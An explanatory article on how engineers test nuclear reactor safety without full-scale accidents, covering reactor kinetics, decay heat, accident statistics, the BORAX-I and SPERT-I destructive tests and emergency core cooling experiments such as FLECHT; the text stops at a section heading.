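# Testing nuclear reactor safety without causing a full-scale accident

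## What can go wrong in a reactor, and why trial and error cannot settle its safety

Engineers test nuclear reactor safety through experiments and calculations to learn how a reactor would behave in an accident. They cannot run a large power station until it breaks, the way manufacturers can with cars and jet engines, because the most serious failure would melt the fuel and could spread radioactive material over land where people live. Since the early 1950s, they have instead combined evidence from smaller experiments, calculations, and real accidents.

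A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and the heat raises steam for a turbine. The fuel sits in the core, usually as ceramic pellets inside thin metal tubes called cladding. In most of the world's plants, ordinary water flows between the tubes. The water carries the heat away and slows down the neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium atoms. Most of what can go wrong involves one of these two functions.

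### The chain reaction and its delayed neutrons

A neutron that strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 can split it into two lighter fragments, releasing heat and, on average, about 2.4 new neutrons. Some of these escape from the core, and others are absorbed by material that does not split. If exactly one neutron from each fission goes on to cause another fission, power holds steady. Engineers call this state critical, and it is the normal running condition. The multiplication factor k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Reactivity, written ρ and equal to (k − 1)/k, measures how far the reactor is from critical. Power is constant when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive, and falls when it is negative.

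Even very small values of ρ matter because neutron generations are so short. In *Fundamentals of Nuclear Engineering*, a lecture course on the website of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Bickel puts the life of a neutron in an ordinary reactor at between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of a second. At the longer figure, 10,000 generations pass every second. If k is 1.001, each generation is a tenth of a percent larger than the last, and the power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for any mechanical device to keep up.

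Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed neutrons, which come from fission fragments that must decay before releasing them. The slowest important source is bromine-87, with a half-life of about 55 seconds. The delayed share of all neutrons is called β, and the rest are prompt neutrons. Although β is small, delayed neutrons greatly lengthen the average time between neutron generations. Canadian teaching notes at nuceng.ca (2004) calculate the effect of a small disturbance, a reactivity of 0.0005, in a heavy-water reactor. Power would rise by 15,000% in ten seconds with prompt neutrons alone, but it rises by 6% when delayed neutrons are included.

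That protection lasts only while the chain reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going. Once ρ reaches β, the prompt neutrons can sustain it by themselves, and the reactor is "prompt critical". Engineers use this threshold as a unit of reactivity, with one dollar equal to β and a cent equal to a hundredth of that. A dollar becomes a smaller amount of reactivity as a core ages, because plutonium builds up in the fuel and gives off fewer delayed neutrons. An old core therefore needs less added reactivity than a fresh one to reach prompt critical.

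The speed of a power rise has its own measure, the reactor period T, which is the time in which power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If P₀ is the starting power, then after t seconds

P = P₀ e^(t/T)

so a shorter period means a faster surge. The link between period and reactivity comes from the standard equation for the rate of change of power:

dP/dt = [(ρ − β)/l] × P + (the contribution of delayed neutrons)

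where l is the lifetime of a prompt neutron. When the reactivity is well above one dollar, power multiplies many times over before the delayed neutrons can arrive in any number, so the last term hardly matters. Drop it, and what remains is plain exponential growth with a period of

T = l/(ρ − β)

Training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives realistic values for a small research reactor of 60 millionths of a second for the neutron lifetime and 0.007 for β. For an added reactivity of 0.0025, or 36 cents, the IAEA calculates that power rises by about 5% in a second, which an operator could comfortably follow. At about five times that reactivity, 0.012 or $1.71, the formula gives a period of 0.00006/0.005, or 0.012 seconds, and power grows about 4,000-fold in a tenth of a second. The equations as written here hold only while the reactor is making too little heat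 to affect its own reactivity.

### Feedback and scram

In a reactor at power, heat affects reactivity, and the direction of the effect is perhaps the most important safety property of a design. A feedback coefficient gives the change in reactivity for each degree of warming, or for each percent of the water that turns to steam. When power rises, feedback with a negative coefficient pushes it back down, while feedback with a positive coefficient drives it higher.

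The fastest feedback comes from the fuel. As uranium-238 heats up, its atoms vibrate harder and capture neutrons over a wider band of energies, removing them from the chain reaction. This Doppler effect acts almost at once because the heat is produced in the fuel itself. Feedback from the water is slower because the heat must first cross the cladding. According to the *Lecture 20 notes* from a reactor course at Brigham Young University, the NRC requires the prompt coefficient to be negative.

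The effect of boiling on reactivity depends on the reactor's design. In reactors where the same water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, the chain reaction weakens as bubbles form, because steam is bad at slowing neutrons. The void coefficient (the change in reactivity when steam replaces liquid water in the core) is then normally negative. In the Canadian CANDU design, a separate tank of heavy water does most of the slowing, so the chain reaction continues if the coolant is lost. Losing the coolant adds reactivity and raises power, according to nuceng.ca's *reactivity feedback examples*, and CANDU safety analysts have to show that the shutdown systems can handle this.

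Those shutdown systems scram the reactor, meaning they shut it down rapidly, normally by inserting control rods that absorb neutrons. Instruments trigger a scram automatically when power is too high or rises too fast. Bickel shows that fission power then drops almost immediately to β/(β + r) of its former level, where r is the reactivity the rods remove. Rods that remove nine dollars of reactivity (r = 9β) would therefore cut it to a tenth, and the remainder fades as the sources of delayed neutrons decay.

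But rods are heavy and take a second or so to travel. In the $1.71 example above, more than eighty periods would pass in one second. A scram can therefore stop a reactor whose power is rising slowly, but not one that has gone well past prompt critical. Only negative feedback, or the core blowing itself apart, is fast enough to stop that surge. The consequences are disastrous unless some feedback mechanism cancels the reactivity (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2009).

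### Too much power, or too little cooling

There are two basic ways to lose a reactor core. One is a power excursion, a rapid rise in power that adds heat to the fuel faster than anything can remove it. In the early 1950s, reactor designers did not know how such an event would end. *Imagining the Worst*, a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's own history, lists the questions then open: whether a rising temperature would encourage or discourage the chain reaction, and what the worst outcome could be if both the automatic controls and the operators failed to scram the reactor.

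The other way is to lose the cooling, and here stopping the chain reaction is not enough. The fragments of split atoms are radioactive and go on releasing heat after fission has ended. No control rod affects this decay heat. A standard approximation gives it as a fraction of the power at which the reactor was running:

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + s)^(−0.2)]

where t is the time since shutdown and s the time the reactor had been running before it, both in seconds. Textbooks usually credit the formula to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner. The credit may be wrong: Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* reports that neither of the papers usually cited appears to contain it, and Hokkaido University (2025) attributes the same expression to Borst and Wheeler. The leading constant also varies by several percent from book to book. None of this matters much for rough work.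 The Hokkaido note compares the formula with a detailed calculation that tracks 1,300 fission products and finds good agreement, while Argonne expects such expressions to overstate the heat, by a factor of two at most.

For a large plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat (about 1,000 megawatts of electricity) and shuts down after a year of steady running, t is 3,600 and s is about 31.5 million one hour after shutdown. The two terms in the bracket are 0.194 and 0.032, and multiplying their difference, 0.163, by 0.066 gives 0.0107. The reactor is still producing about 1% of its full power, or roughly 30 megawatts, which is enough to boil away some fifty tonnes of water an hour. Because the formula is a power law and not an exponential, the heat output falls steeply at first and then very slowly. About 14 megawatts remain after a day, and nearly 8 after a week.

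So a reactor can shut down as designed and still melt. If a pipe breaks and the water drains out (a loss-of-coolant accident), a core with a negative void coefficient stops its chain reaction but still overheats unless an emergency core cooling system, a set of pumps and tanks, restores the water. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the reactors that were running scrammed when the earthquake struck. The difficulty afterwards was removing decay heat. In *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat*, Yoshida treats this heat as the focal problem of the accident.

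### Weinberg's argument

Building a nuclear plant and breaking it to test its safety would be enormously expensive, badly contaminate the ground, and teach engineers little. They would learn what happens after one pipe break, of one size, at one moment in the life of the fuel, but a safety case has to cover a great many combinations. They would also not learn how often such an accident will happen on its own.

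Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, thought that this second matter could not be settled in practice, although unlimited time and money could conceivably settle it. In *Science and trans-science*, Weinberg (1972) called questions of fact "trans-scientific" if they can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer them. His first example was whether a very low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Finding out by direct experiment, at 95% confidence, would take about eight billion mice.

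Weinberg's next example was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Analysts at the time estimated it by drawing trees of component failures and multiplying the failure rates, which gave figures such as one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg called these calculations suspect because the totals were extremely small and nobody could prove that the trees included every way a plant could fail. Nobody could check the figures by observation either, because that would require building perhaps a thousand reactors and running them for ten thousand years.

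Weinberg argued that only some questions about reactor safety lie beyond science. He regarded it as a scientific fact that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless something else intervened. But he considered it a trans-scientific question whether all the rods could ever fail together, and experts with sound credentials disagreed about the answer. Much of the testing that engineers went on to do addresses the scientific kind of question. It shows what a core does after certain failures, but not how often those failures will happen.

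Weinberg also noticed that size alone makes large machines partly untestable. Jet engine builders can make a full-scale prototype and fix what breaks, but this isn't feasible for a very large reactor or a dam. Such structures may last a century, so it would make little sense to wait for one to show its weaknesses before building the next. Engineers compensate by designing for conditions worse than they expect, using judgement and the available budget to decide how much worse.

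*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter with the same title as Weinberg's essay and published in the same journal, accepted his distinction but objected that he had grouped questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. Accident probability does not fit neatly into either category. Weinberg came to a similar view in the 1980s, when he conceded in a chapter of the National Academies' *Science and Its Limits* that operating experience slowly removes the uncertainty about how often accidents occur. The rate at which it does so can be calculated.

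### Counting reactor-years

Suppose accidents happen at random, at a constant rate of r per reactor per year. The chance of seeing none in n reactor-years is then e^(−rn). A clean record would be surprising if the rate made this chance 5% or less, so an observer can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. The chance is exactly 5% when rn is about 3.0, so after n reactor-years without an accident, the rate is probably below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

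Weinberg's chapter contains a calculation of this kind. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was the first in a commercial light-water reactor (the common type, which is cooled by ordinary water), and about 1,500 reactor-years had since passed without another. If the true rate were one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without one would have been only 22%. An observer could reject that rate, but with only 78% confidence.

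Designers want to claim far lower rates. To show by experience alone that a severe accident happens less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, the industry would need 300,000 reactor-years without one. In January 2026 the IAEA put the world's cumulative total at 20,551. By July there were 417 reactors in operation, according to the IAEA's *Age Distribution*, so the total grows by a little over 400 a year. Counting from zero, today's fleet would need about 720 years to reach 300,000. To show Weinberg's figure of one in ten million, the imaginary thousand reactors would have to run for 30,000 years instead of 10,000.

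The industry's record of 20,551 reactor-years also includes core melts at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl and in three units at Fukushima Daiichi. Counting only those five, the raw average is about one per 4,100 reactor-years, though a stricter or looser definition of a melted core would change the count. Had there been no severe accidents, the same record would support an upper bound of about one per 6,900 reactor-years.

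Such an average is hard to interpret because it pools designs with little in common, and plants from the 1970s that their owners have since rebuilt in important ways. The three Fukushima cores failed because of one tsunami, which violates the assumption that accidents are independent. A new design has no reactor-years of its own. Each time engineers change plants in response to an accident, the earlier record becomes a poorer guide to the safety of the changed plants.

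In the mid-1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, hired a contractor to estimate the odds of a major reactor accident from operating data. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the data could show only that such an accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. That limit allowed for up to two accidents a year in a future fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which combined failure data with judgement, put the odds between one in 100 million and one in ten thousand trillion. Even the top of that range was 200,000 times lower than the limit from operating data, and reactors could not build up enough operating experience to resolve the difference before the new plants were built.

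### What engineers used instead

Several kinds of evidence filled the gap. From 1953, teams in the Idaho desert built small reactors and provoked power excursions in them, in a few cases until the reactor was wrecked. Separate-effects tests isolate a single phenomenon, such as water rewetting a bundle of very hot fuel rods. Integral tests take a whole cooling system, usually a scaled-down one, through an accident from start to finish, and engineers then use computer programs called system codes to apply the findings to full-size plants. Operators of a few reactors cut off the cooling at full power, with the automatic scram disabled, to see whether feedback alone would shut the reactor down. Experimenters also melt small quantities of fuel and structural metal to study corium, the molten mixture that a failed core turns into. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates accident frequency from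 the failure rates of components and people, much as the fault trees that Weinberg distrusted did. Actual accidents also provide evidence, and several of them began during a test.

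## Power-surge tests that destroyed small reactors

Many early reactor designers thought that water should never boil in a core, because steam bubbles might make the chain reaction erratic. Samuel Untermyer, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, had seen the aftermath of a control rod being accidentally withdrawn from a small reactor in Chicago. According to Idaho National Laboratory, he suspected that bubbles would instead slow the reaction until it stopped by itself. In 1953 Argonne built a reactor in the Idaho desert to test this idea and called it BORAX-I, from "Boiling Water Reactor Experiment".

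### Letting steam stop the surge

BORAX-I had a small core of aluminium-clad uranium plates in an open tank of water, partly sunk in the ground. Its operators sat in a trailer 800 metres away. The void coefficient was strongly negative, with each percent of the core's water that turned to steam reducing reactivity by about 0.0027. Boiling roughly 15% of the water would therefore cancel a reactivity insertion of 0.04, if the steam formed in time.

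*Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* (Dietrich, 1955) describes how the operators started a power surge. Four of the five control rods worked in the usual way. The fifth, at the centre, had springs that could throw it downward out of the core, which added reactivity. The operators inserted this rod just far enough to absorb the reactivity they wanted to add, and raised the other four until the reactor was critical at about one watt. They then released the springs to eject the central rod.

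Power rose exponentially, the plates heated up, and the water touching them boiled. The steam pushed water out of the core, which stopped the surge. In most runs with cold water, the steam removed more reactivity than the rod had added, so power collapsed before settling between 1 and 10 megawatts. A timer then drove in the remaining rods.

Each run added a little more reactivity than the one before and so had a shorter period. The team extrapolated from earlier results to choose steps that looked safe. In 1953, with the water already at boiling point, they reached a period of 5 milliseconds. Water shot about nine metres out of the tank, and the pressure bent the plates so badly that the control rods jammed. The team straightened the plates, but after that even mild tests bent them again.

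Cold water is the harsher case because the plates have to get hotter before enough steam forms. With one exception, the 1954 cold-water tests used periods no shorter than about 13 milliseconds.

### The last BORAX-I test

By the summer of 1954, Argonne was planning a replacement for BORAX-I, and the team proposed to destroy the old reactor with a single very fast power surge. Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that the worst imaginable result was having to close the site for some weeks to decontaminate it.

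The team wanted the fuel plates to just begin to melt. They estimated, from what Dietrich calls "very meager" data on cold water, that ejecting a rod worth 0.04 would give a period of 2.0 to 2.5 milliseconds. The surge would release about 80 megawatt-seconds of energy and melt about 4% of the plates, at the centre of the core.

The formula for a reactor well past prompt critical, T = l/(ρ − β), gives the lower end of that range. The neutron lifetime l in BORAX-I was 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ seconds, and Spano and Miller, in *SPERT I Destructive Test Program Safety Analysis Report*, take the delayed fraction β as 0.0075. So

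T = 0.000065/(0.040 − 0.0075) = 0.0020 seconds

On 22 July the instruments recorded a period of 2.6 milliseconds. The power surged before the rod was fully out of the core. At that period, power climbs from one watt to ten billion watts in 60 milliseconds, while the rod could take up to a quarter of a second to leave the core. Dietrich reports a calculation, made before the test, that the shutdown would begin when the rod had added about 80% of its reactivity. Using a reactivity of 0.0326 in the formula instead of 0.040 gives 2.6 milliseconds, which matches the measurement.

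The surge released about 135 megawatt-seconds of energy, some 70% more than predicted, and melted most of the core. For a few thousandths of a second, power peaked at between 13 and 20 gigawatts, several times the heat output of a large power station. The explosion burst the steel tank and threw the one-tonne control rod mechanism about nine metres into the air. Zinn shouted to the operator, Harold Lichtenberger, to put the rods back in, and Lichtenberger replied that one of them was flying through the air. The explosion also scattered pieces of fuel up to 90 metres away.

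Dietrich blamed the low energy estimate on the uncertainty of extrapolating from so few tests. With all the 1954 results plotted together, and an allowance for the heat needed to bring the plates to boiling point, the last surge lay roughly on the same line as the mild ones. Extrapolating peak power gave 14 gigawatts, also within the measured range.

The explosion was harder to explain. A dent inside a recovered pressure gauge showed that the pressure reached at least 6,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and probably more than 10,000. Normal air pressure is about 15 psi. Dietrich thought steam alone might have produced this pressure, but he could not rule out a violent chemical reaction between molten aluminium and water. The surviving records also did not show whether the explosion began before or after the surge ended.

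### SPERT-I and the gap in the data

The AEC hoped to put small reactors on university campuses, but Warren Nyer, one of the Idaho engineers, recalled its concern about "all these graduate students mucking around the reactors". It asked Phillips Petroleum, which ran much of the Idaho site, to find out how much reactivity such reactors could withstand. The resulting programme, the Special Power Excursion Reactor Test (SPERT), began in 1955 with surges that did little or no damage, though its staff had planned from the start to destroy reactors as well.

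The SPERT team began destructive tests in 1962. Earlier tests on plate-type cores had reached periods of about 8 milliseconds with nothing worse than bent plates, but BORAX-I had blown up at 2.6 milliseconds. The team set out to approach the point where the behaviour changed in steps, replacing damaged fuel as they went.

Their reactor, SPERT-I, resembled BORAX-I: 270 aluminium-clad plates in an open tank, with a central rod that could be shot out of the core. Miller, Sola and McCardell (1964), in *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program*, found that its peak power followed a simple rule over a wide range of periods:

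peak power = 0.13 × (1/T)^1.72

with power in megawatts and T in seconds. For a period of 5 milliseconds this gives about 1,180 megawatts, and the test at that period produced 1,130.

Fuel first melted in the 5.0-millisecond test, over about 0.5% of the total plate area. A second test, at 4.6 milliseconds, melted about 2% and warped nearly 80% of the plates beyond reuse. In both tests, the pressure stayed below 10 psi and matched extrapolations from gentler tests.

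The team then took a larger step, choosing a period of 3.3 milliseconds, which they expected to melt about 40% of the core. They predicted a peak of 2.3 gigawatts and an energy release of 33 megawatt-seconds. In the test on 5 November 1962, the period was 3.2 milliseconds, power peaked at 2.3 gigawatts and the reactor released 31 megawatt-seconds. Boiling produced a pressure pulse of about 35 psi, slightly more than predicted, and the power fell as it had in every earlier test.

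The core exploded about 15 milliseconds after power peaked, when power had already fallen below 5% of its maximum. One gauge recorded a pressure rise from zero to about 2,800 psi in less than a third of a millisecond. The AEC's *Quarterly Technical Report, SPERT Project* (1963) estimated from bent gauges and core parts that the pressure peaked between 3,000 and 4,000 psi, roughly a hundred times that of the boiling pulse.

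| Test | Period (ms) | Reactivity at work | Melting | Highest pressure (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPERT-I | 5.0 | about $2.60 | 0.5% of plate area | about 6 |
| SPERT-I | 4.6 | about $2.80 | 2% of plate area | 9 |
| SPERT-I | 3.2 | about $3.50 | about 35% of the core, at least partly | 3,000–4,000 |
| BORAX-I | 2.6 | about $4.30 | most of the core | more than 6,000 |

(The dollar figures for the first two tests and for BORAX-I follow from the measured periods.)

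The test that demolished the core used about 70 cents more reactivity than one that damaged some fuel. Miller and colleagues wrote that the explosion was "qualitatively absent in all previous tests" and in that sense not predictable. Their forecasts of power and energy were excellent, but their pressure forecast failed because it was based on ordinary boiling, which was not what destroyed the reactor.

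In their safety analysis, written five months before the explosion, Spano and Miller warned that even a short extrapolation could fail if the next test crossed a threshold. They had suspected that melting might be one, so the team melted very little fuel at first. When the 5.0-millisecond test produced no jump in pressure, they correctly concluded that melting alone did not cause an explosion, but they still did not know where the real threshold lay. They extrapolated that a 2-millisecond test would produce less than 25 psi, which they considered their least reliable estimate.

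The team prepared for an explosion because of what had happened at BORAX-I. They could not have predicted one from SPERT-I's own measurements. Even afterwards, with only one explosion as evidence, they could say only that the threshold for this core was between 4.6 and 3.2 milliseconds.

### How the core could explode after shutting down

Miller and colleagues traced the explosion to warped plates. As the uranium-bearing middle of a plate heated, it expanded, but the cooler cladding and edges held it back, so the plate buckled into ripples. After the 4.6-millisecond test, some ripples were more than 5.5 millimetres high. The water channels between the plates were only about 4.5 millimetres wide, so neighbouring plates touched and fused.

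In the last test, they argued, buckled plates trapped pockets of water between them. At first, a film of steam kept the water off the hot metal. Where the film collapsed, the water touched aluminium at or near its melting point, became much hotter than its normal boiling point and flashed into steam. The burst threw small pieces of molten metal into the surrounding water, exposing far more hot surface, which made more steam and broke up more plates. Engineers call this a steam explosion. The hazard was already known in foundries. An earlier study of molten aluminium spills had found that the violent explosions happened when metal suddenly covered a thin layer of water.

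The main rival explanation was still the chemical reaction. Aluminium oxide in the debris showed that about 200 grams of metal had reacted with water, releasing some 4 megawatt-seconds. But in laboratory experiments that sprayed very hot molten aluminium into water, the pressure took 10 to 15 milliseconds to peak and stayed below 200 psi. Pieces of SPERT plate heated quickly in TREAT, another Idaho reactor, did not explode either. A fast reaction seemed to need finely divided metal, so something else would have had to break up the fuel first. Miller and colleagues concluded that the reaction had added to the explosion but had not started it.

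That is a good argument against the rival explanation, but weaker evidence for a steam explosion. No instrument recorded the trapped water, and the report describes the trigger only as likely. The evidence on timing is much firmer. The surge was essentially over when the core exploded, so the explosion did not result from the reactor failing to shut itself down. Miller and colleagues thought the same might be true of BORAX-I, where a larger surge would have melted the plates sooner and made the surge and the explosion harder to tell apart. They also saw a likely parallel in the SL-1 reactor, which had exploded by accident in 1961.

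### Keeping the damage small

Neither team could predict its reactor's explosion, but no one received a serious dose of radiation. The simplest protection was distance, since both reactors stood on a large government reservation in the desert and the crews worked half a mile away.

The BORAX-I test also depended on the weather. It was scheduled for 21 July, but the meteorologist called it off because the wind was wrong. The next morning a light wind blew towards empty desert, and the test went ahead. Highway patrol officers stood ready to close the nearby road, and drivers warmed up the evacuation buses. Radiation at 800 metres briefly exceeded 400 milliroentgens (about 4 millisieverts) an hour, then dropped to 25 milliroentgens an hour within about half a minute.

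Forecasters had predicted steady wind for at least another hour. About two hours after the explosion, the wind reversed, and readings from an air monitor at the site's central buildings rose to five times their normal level before returning to normal by the next day. The rules for SPERT-I required a forecast of three hours of steady wind, and the team waited about two weeks to get one.

Both reactors also had very little radioactive material to release, because fission products build up as a reactor produces energy and neither had produced much. SPERT-I's final burst released 31 megawatt-seconds, which a power station producing 3,000 megawatts of heat generates in about a hundredth of a second. After a year of running, the station's core contains far more fission products, especially long-lived ones. This is the main reason engineers could blow up these reactors in the open air but could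 never do the same with a commercial one.

Spano and Miller's safety analysis added a final margin by using pessimistic assumptions. Their extrapolation gave 60 megawatt-seconds for a 2-millisecond test, but they assumed 200. They also assumed that all the fuel would melt and that an explosion would lift the whole core out of its shielding and set it down in the open. In their scenario, all the radioactive gases escaped, along with half of the iodine and similar elements and 1% of the solids. A slow wind then carried the cloud straight to the control centre, although the rules forbade running the test in such a wind.

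Even then, someone at the control centre would have received about 350 milliroentgens of external radiation in three hours, roughly what an American gets from natural sources in a year. The thyroid dose from breathing the cloud came to 13 rem, against a limit of 300 rem. At the nearest settlement, eight miles away, the external dose was less than one milliroentgen.

The actual release was far smaller. Miller and colleagues estimated that about 0.7% of the fission products escaped, nearly all as unreactive gases, and they detected no iodine. A crew was looking into the wrecked tank about four hours after the test. The prediction of 25 psi was badly wrong, but the crew's safety did not depend on it. Spano and Miller had started by assuming that the core would be destroyed, so they did not need to know what would destroy it.

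### From whole cores to single rods

The two destructive tests are strong evidence that steam can end a very fast power surge in a small core of thin metal plates. *BORAX, SPERT Tests; INL at 70!*, an American Nuclear Society retrospective, goes further and describes them as conclusive proof that a boiling water reactor cannot explode like a bomb. Commercial reactors, however, use thick ceramic pellets, which pass their heat to the water much more slowly. Their fuel is also mostly uranium-238, which causes the Doppler effect. The uranium in the SPERT plates was 93% uranium-235, so that core had almost no Doppler effect and depended on expansion and steam to end the surge.

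The SPERT team therefore turned to fuel closer to that of a power station. Grund and Norton (1963), in *SPERT I Low-Enrichment Oxide Core Destructive Test Program Safety Analysis Report*, planned tests on a core of about 600 steel-clad uranium oxide rods. They again assumed total destruction, this time from a surge with a period of 1.8 milliseconds. But the surges of 1963 and 1964 burst only a few rods, apparently ones that water had leaked into beforehand, and left the rest of the core standing.

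Few later tests destroyed whole reactors. In one, Los Alamos engineers blew apart Kiwi-TNT, a nuclear rocket reactor, in Nevada in January 1965 to study the possible effects of a launch accident.

Miller and colleagues had already suggested a cheaper way to study what triggered the SPERT-I explosion. The explosion had started after the chain reaction was over, and it seemed to have begun in a single fuel assembly, where no more than four plates stood together. Testing a few plates might therefore be enough, perhaps even without nuclear heat.

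Most later tests were done on a smaller scale. In a pulse test, engineers seal one fuel rod, or a few, inside a capsule or water loop at the centre of a "driver" reactor, whose own fuel can survive repeated surges. The driver's neutrons heat the test rod in a fraction of a second, and the rod may crack, burst or melt while the capsule holds the debris. SPERT ran capsule tests of this kind in the late 1960s. Similar tests followed at Idaho's Power Burst Facility, Japan's Nuclear Safety Research Reactor (NSRR) and France's CABRI reactor. These tests cannot reproduce the feedback of a whole core or show how a bursting rod affects a full array of surrounding rods.

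Regulators learned from pulse tests how much heat the fuel can hold before it breaks up. In 1974 the US regulator set a limit of 280 calories per gram, averaged across the hottest pellet, for accidents in which a control rod suddenly leaves the core. In 1980 researchers in Idaho pointed out that people had misread the early data. The figures gave all the energy deposited during a test, but some of that heat had escaped before the fuel reached its peak heat content. With this corrected, the same experiments supported a limit of about 230 calories per gram.

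Tests on used fuel produced a bigger surprise. Most of the early test rods had been fresh or lightly used. In November 1993, a rod that had spent years in a French power station failed in CABRI at only about 30 calories per gram. Specialists have argued ever since about how typical that heavily corroded rod was. But further tests at CABRI and NSRR showed that cladding can become brittle as it absorbs hydrogen from the cooling water, and can then crack when the hot fuel swells against it. US guidance issued in 2020 keeps 230 calories per gram as a ceiling for fuel that must stay coolable, and sets lower thresholds for cladding failure that fall as the hydrogen content rises. The earlier measurements were sound but, as at SPERT-I, had not covered the conditions in which the fuel behaved differently.

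TREAT, the reactor that once heated pieces of SPERT plate, restarted in 2017 after 23 years out of use. Its operators have since used power pulses to test new fuels meant to withstand accidents better, and fuel that power companies want to keep in their reactors for longer.

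## Tests of single phenomena and the dispute over emergency cooling

The BORAX and SPERT tests showed what happens when a core makes too much heat. By the mid-1960s, designers of large power stations were more worried about losing the water that carries the heat away. Engineers divided such an accident into stages and studied the physics of each stage on test rigs.

### Three stages of a large pipe break

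Most of the argument concerned pressurised-water reactors, which keep their cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure so that it stays liquid at around 300 °C. Engineers assumed that the worst case was a clean break of the largest cooling pipe, with water pouring from both ends.

The first stage, blowdown, lasts less than a minute. The pressure collapses, and most of the water flashes to steam and rushes out of the break. The loss of water stops the chain reaction, but the fuel pellets are still about 2,200 °C at their centres, while the cladding around them is little more than 300 °C. Without the flow of water, this stored heat spreads outward and raises the cladding temperature by hundreds of degrees. Once the reactor's pressure falls low enough, tanks of water under gas pressure, called accumulators, start to empty into the inlet pipes. Their water is meant to run down the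 gap between the vessel wall and the core, but steam rushing up the same gap can sweep it out of the break.

Refill begins when the steam flow weakens enough for water to collect at the bottom of the vessel. The core is almost dry, and decay heat warms the rods by several degrees a second. The emergency core cooling system has to fill the space below the core before the cladding gets too hot.

In the last stage, reflood, water rises around the rods. At first a film of steam keeps the water off the hottest metal, but boiling lower down sends up steam and droplets that cool the upper parts of the rods. The cladding temperature peaks and begins to fall, and the water eventually wets the rods from the bottom up. The new steam must escape through the cooling pipes, and its pressure pushes back against the incoming water. The level may rise only about an inch a second in a core 144 inches tall.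 The emergency system must keep enough water in the outer gap to overcome that pressure, then keep removing decay heat for months.

### Why containment was no longer enough

Until the mid-1960s, the AEC relied on the containment building, the sealed shell around a reactor, to hold in radioactivity even if the core melted. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of American nuclear regulation, describes how larger reactors undermined that confidence. The second unit planned at Indian Point, near New York City, would produce 916 megawatts of electricity, about three times as much as the first. A bigger core gives off more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged their containments in proportion.

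In 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviewed licence applications for the AEC, asked what would happen if one of these cores melted. The molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor, which engineers nicknamed the China syndrome. It might also set off a steam or chemical explosion that could burst the building. Neither of the two manufacturers involved, General Electric and Westinghouse, had a sure way to stop the molten fuel. Westinghouse offered to install a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel, but did not treat it as a proven safeguard.

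An AEC task force reported in October 1967 that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain that existing containments would hold. It was satisfied with the emergency cooling designs, although some members privately thought many of its conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact". The containment and the cooling system could no longer count as independent barriers, because a cooling failure might also breach the containment. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which no one had tested in a real accident and which some older plants almost entirely lacked.

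The AEC planned to test emergency cooling in a small reactor called LOFT. The first nuclear experiments were due in 1971 but did not take place until 1978. In the meantime, the AEC licensed plants based on calculations and smaller tests.

### FLECHT: reflooding electric fuel rods

The main evidence on reflood came from separate-effects tests called FLECHT (Full Length Emergency Cooling Heat Transfer). The AEC paid Westinghouse and General Electric to run them (Leyse 2018, *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era*). Engineers built bundles of 12-foot rods, the length of real fuel, with electric heaters in place of uranium. They heated the rods to accident temperatures and then cooled them with water, while thermocouples recorded temperatures along the bundle.

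From these readings, engineers worked out the heat transfer coefficient h, which measures how well the water and steam cool the metal:

h = q/(T_clad − T_sat)

Here q is the heat leaving each square metre of cladding per second, T_clad is the cladding temperature and T_sat is the boiling point of water at the test pressure. Experimenters repeated the test with different flooding rates, pressures and starting temperatures so that they could fit a formula for h and use it in the computer programs that simulated accidents in real plants.

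Setting the flooding rate by hand made the tests easy to interpret, but in a reactor the rate depends on how strongly steam resists the incoming water. FLECHT could therefore measure how well a given flow of water cools the rods, but not determine whether a real core would receive that flow. Most of the rods also had stainless steel cladding, which reacts less strongly with steam than the zirconium alloy in power reactors. The rods stood in even rows, whereas cladding in a reactor might swell and narrow the channels between them.

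Westinghouse ran some tests with zirconium cladding. In one, Run 9573 on 11 December 1970, about 16 inches of the bundle burned in the steam and then shattered as it cooled. Westinghouse reported that the rest of the bundle was in excellent condition and treated the first 18 seconds of data as valid.

Leyse, whose father worked on that test, petitioned the NRC in 2009, arguing that the agency's computer models underestimate the reaction between zirconium and steam. An NRC simulation put the cladding in the burned section at 2,350 °F after 18 seconds. Westinghouse had reported more than 2,500 °F there a fifth of a second later. The NRC's staff nevertheless concluded in 2016 that the rules did not need to change. The test is weak evidence that the models are wrong in general, because it was a single run and Westinghouse inferred the higher temperature from the failure of the heaters rather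 than measuring it. But the simulations the staff had cited in the models' favour covered only the part of the bundle that did not burn, so they do not refute Leyse's claim.

Critics also objected that the companies running FLECHT sold the cooling systems whose safety case depended on the tests. This conflict of interest is a stronger reason to ask who chose the test conditions and who decided which results mattered than to doubt the temperature readings, which Leyse himself relies on.

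### Semiscale: the water that missed the core

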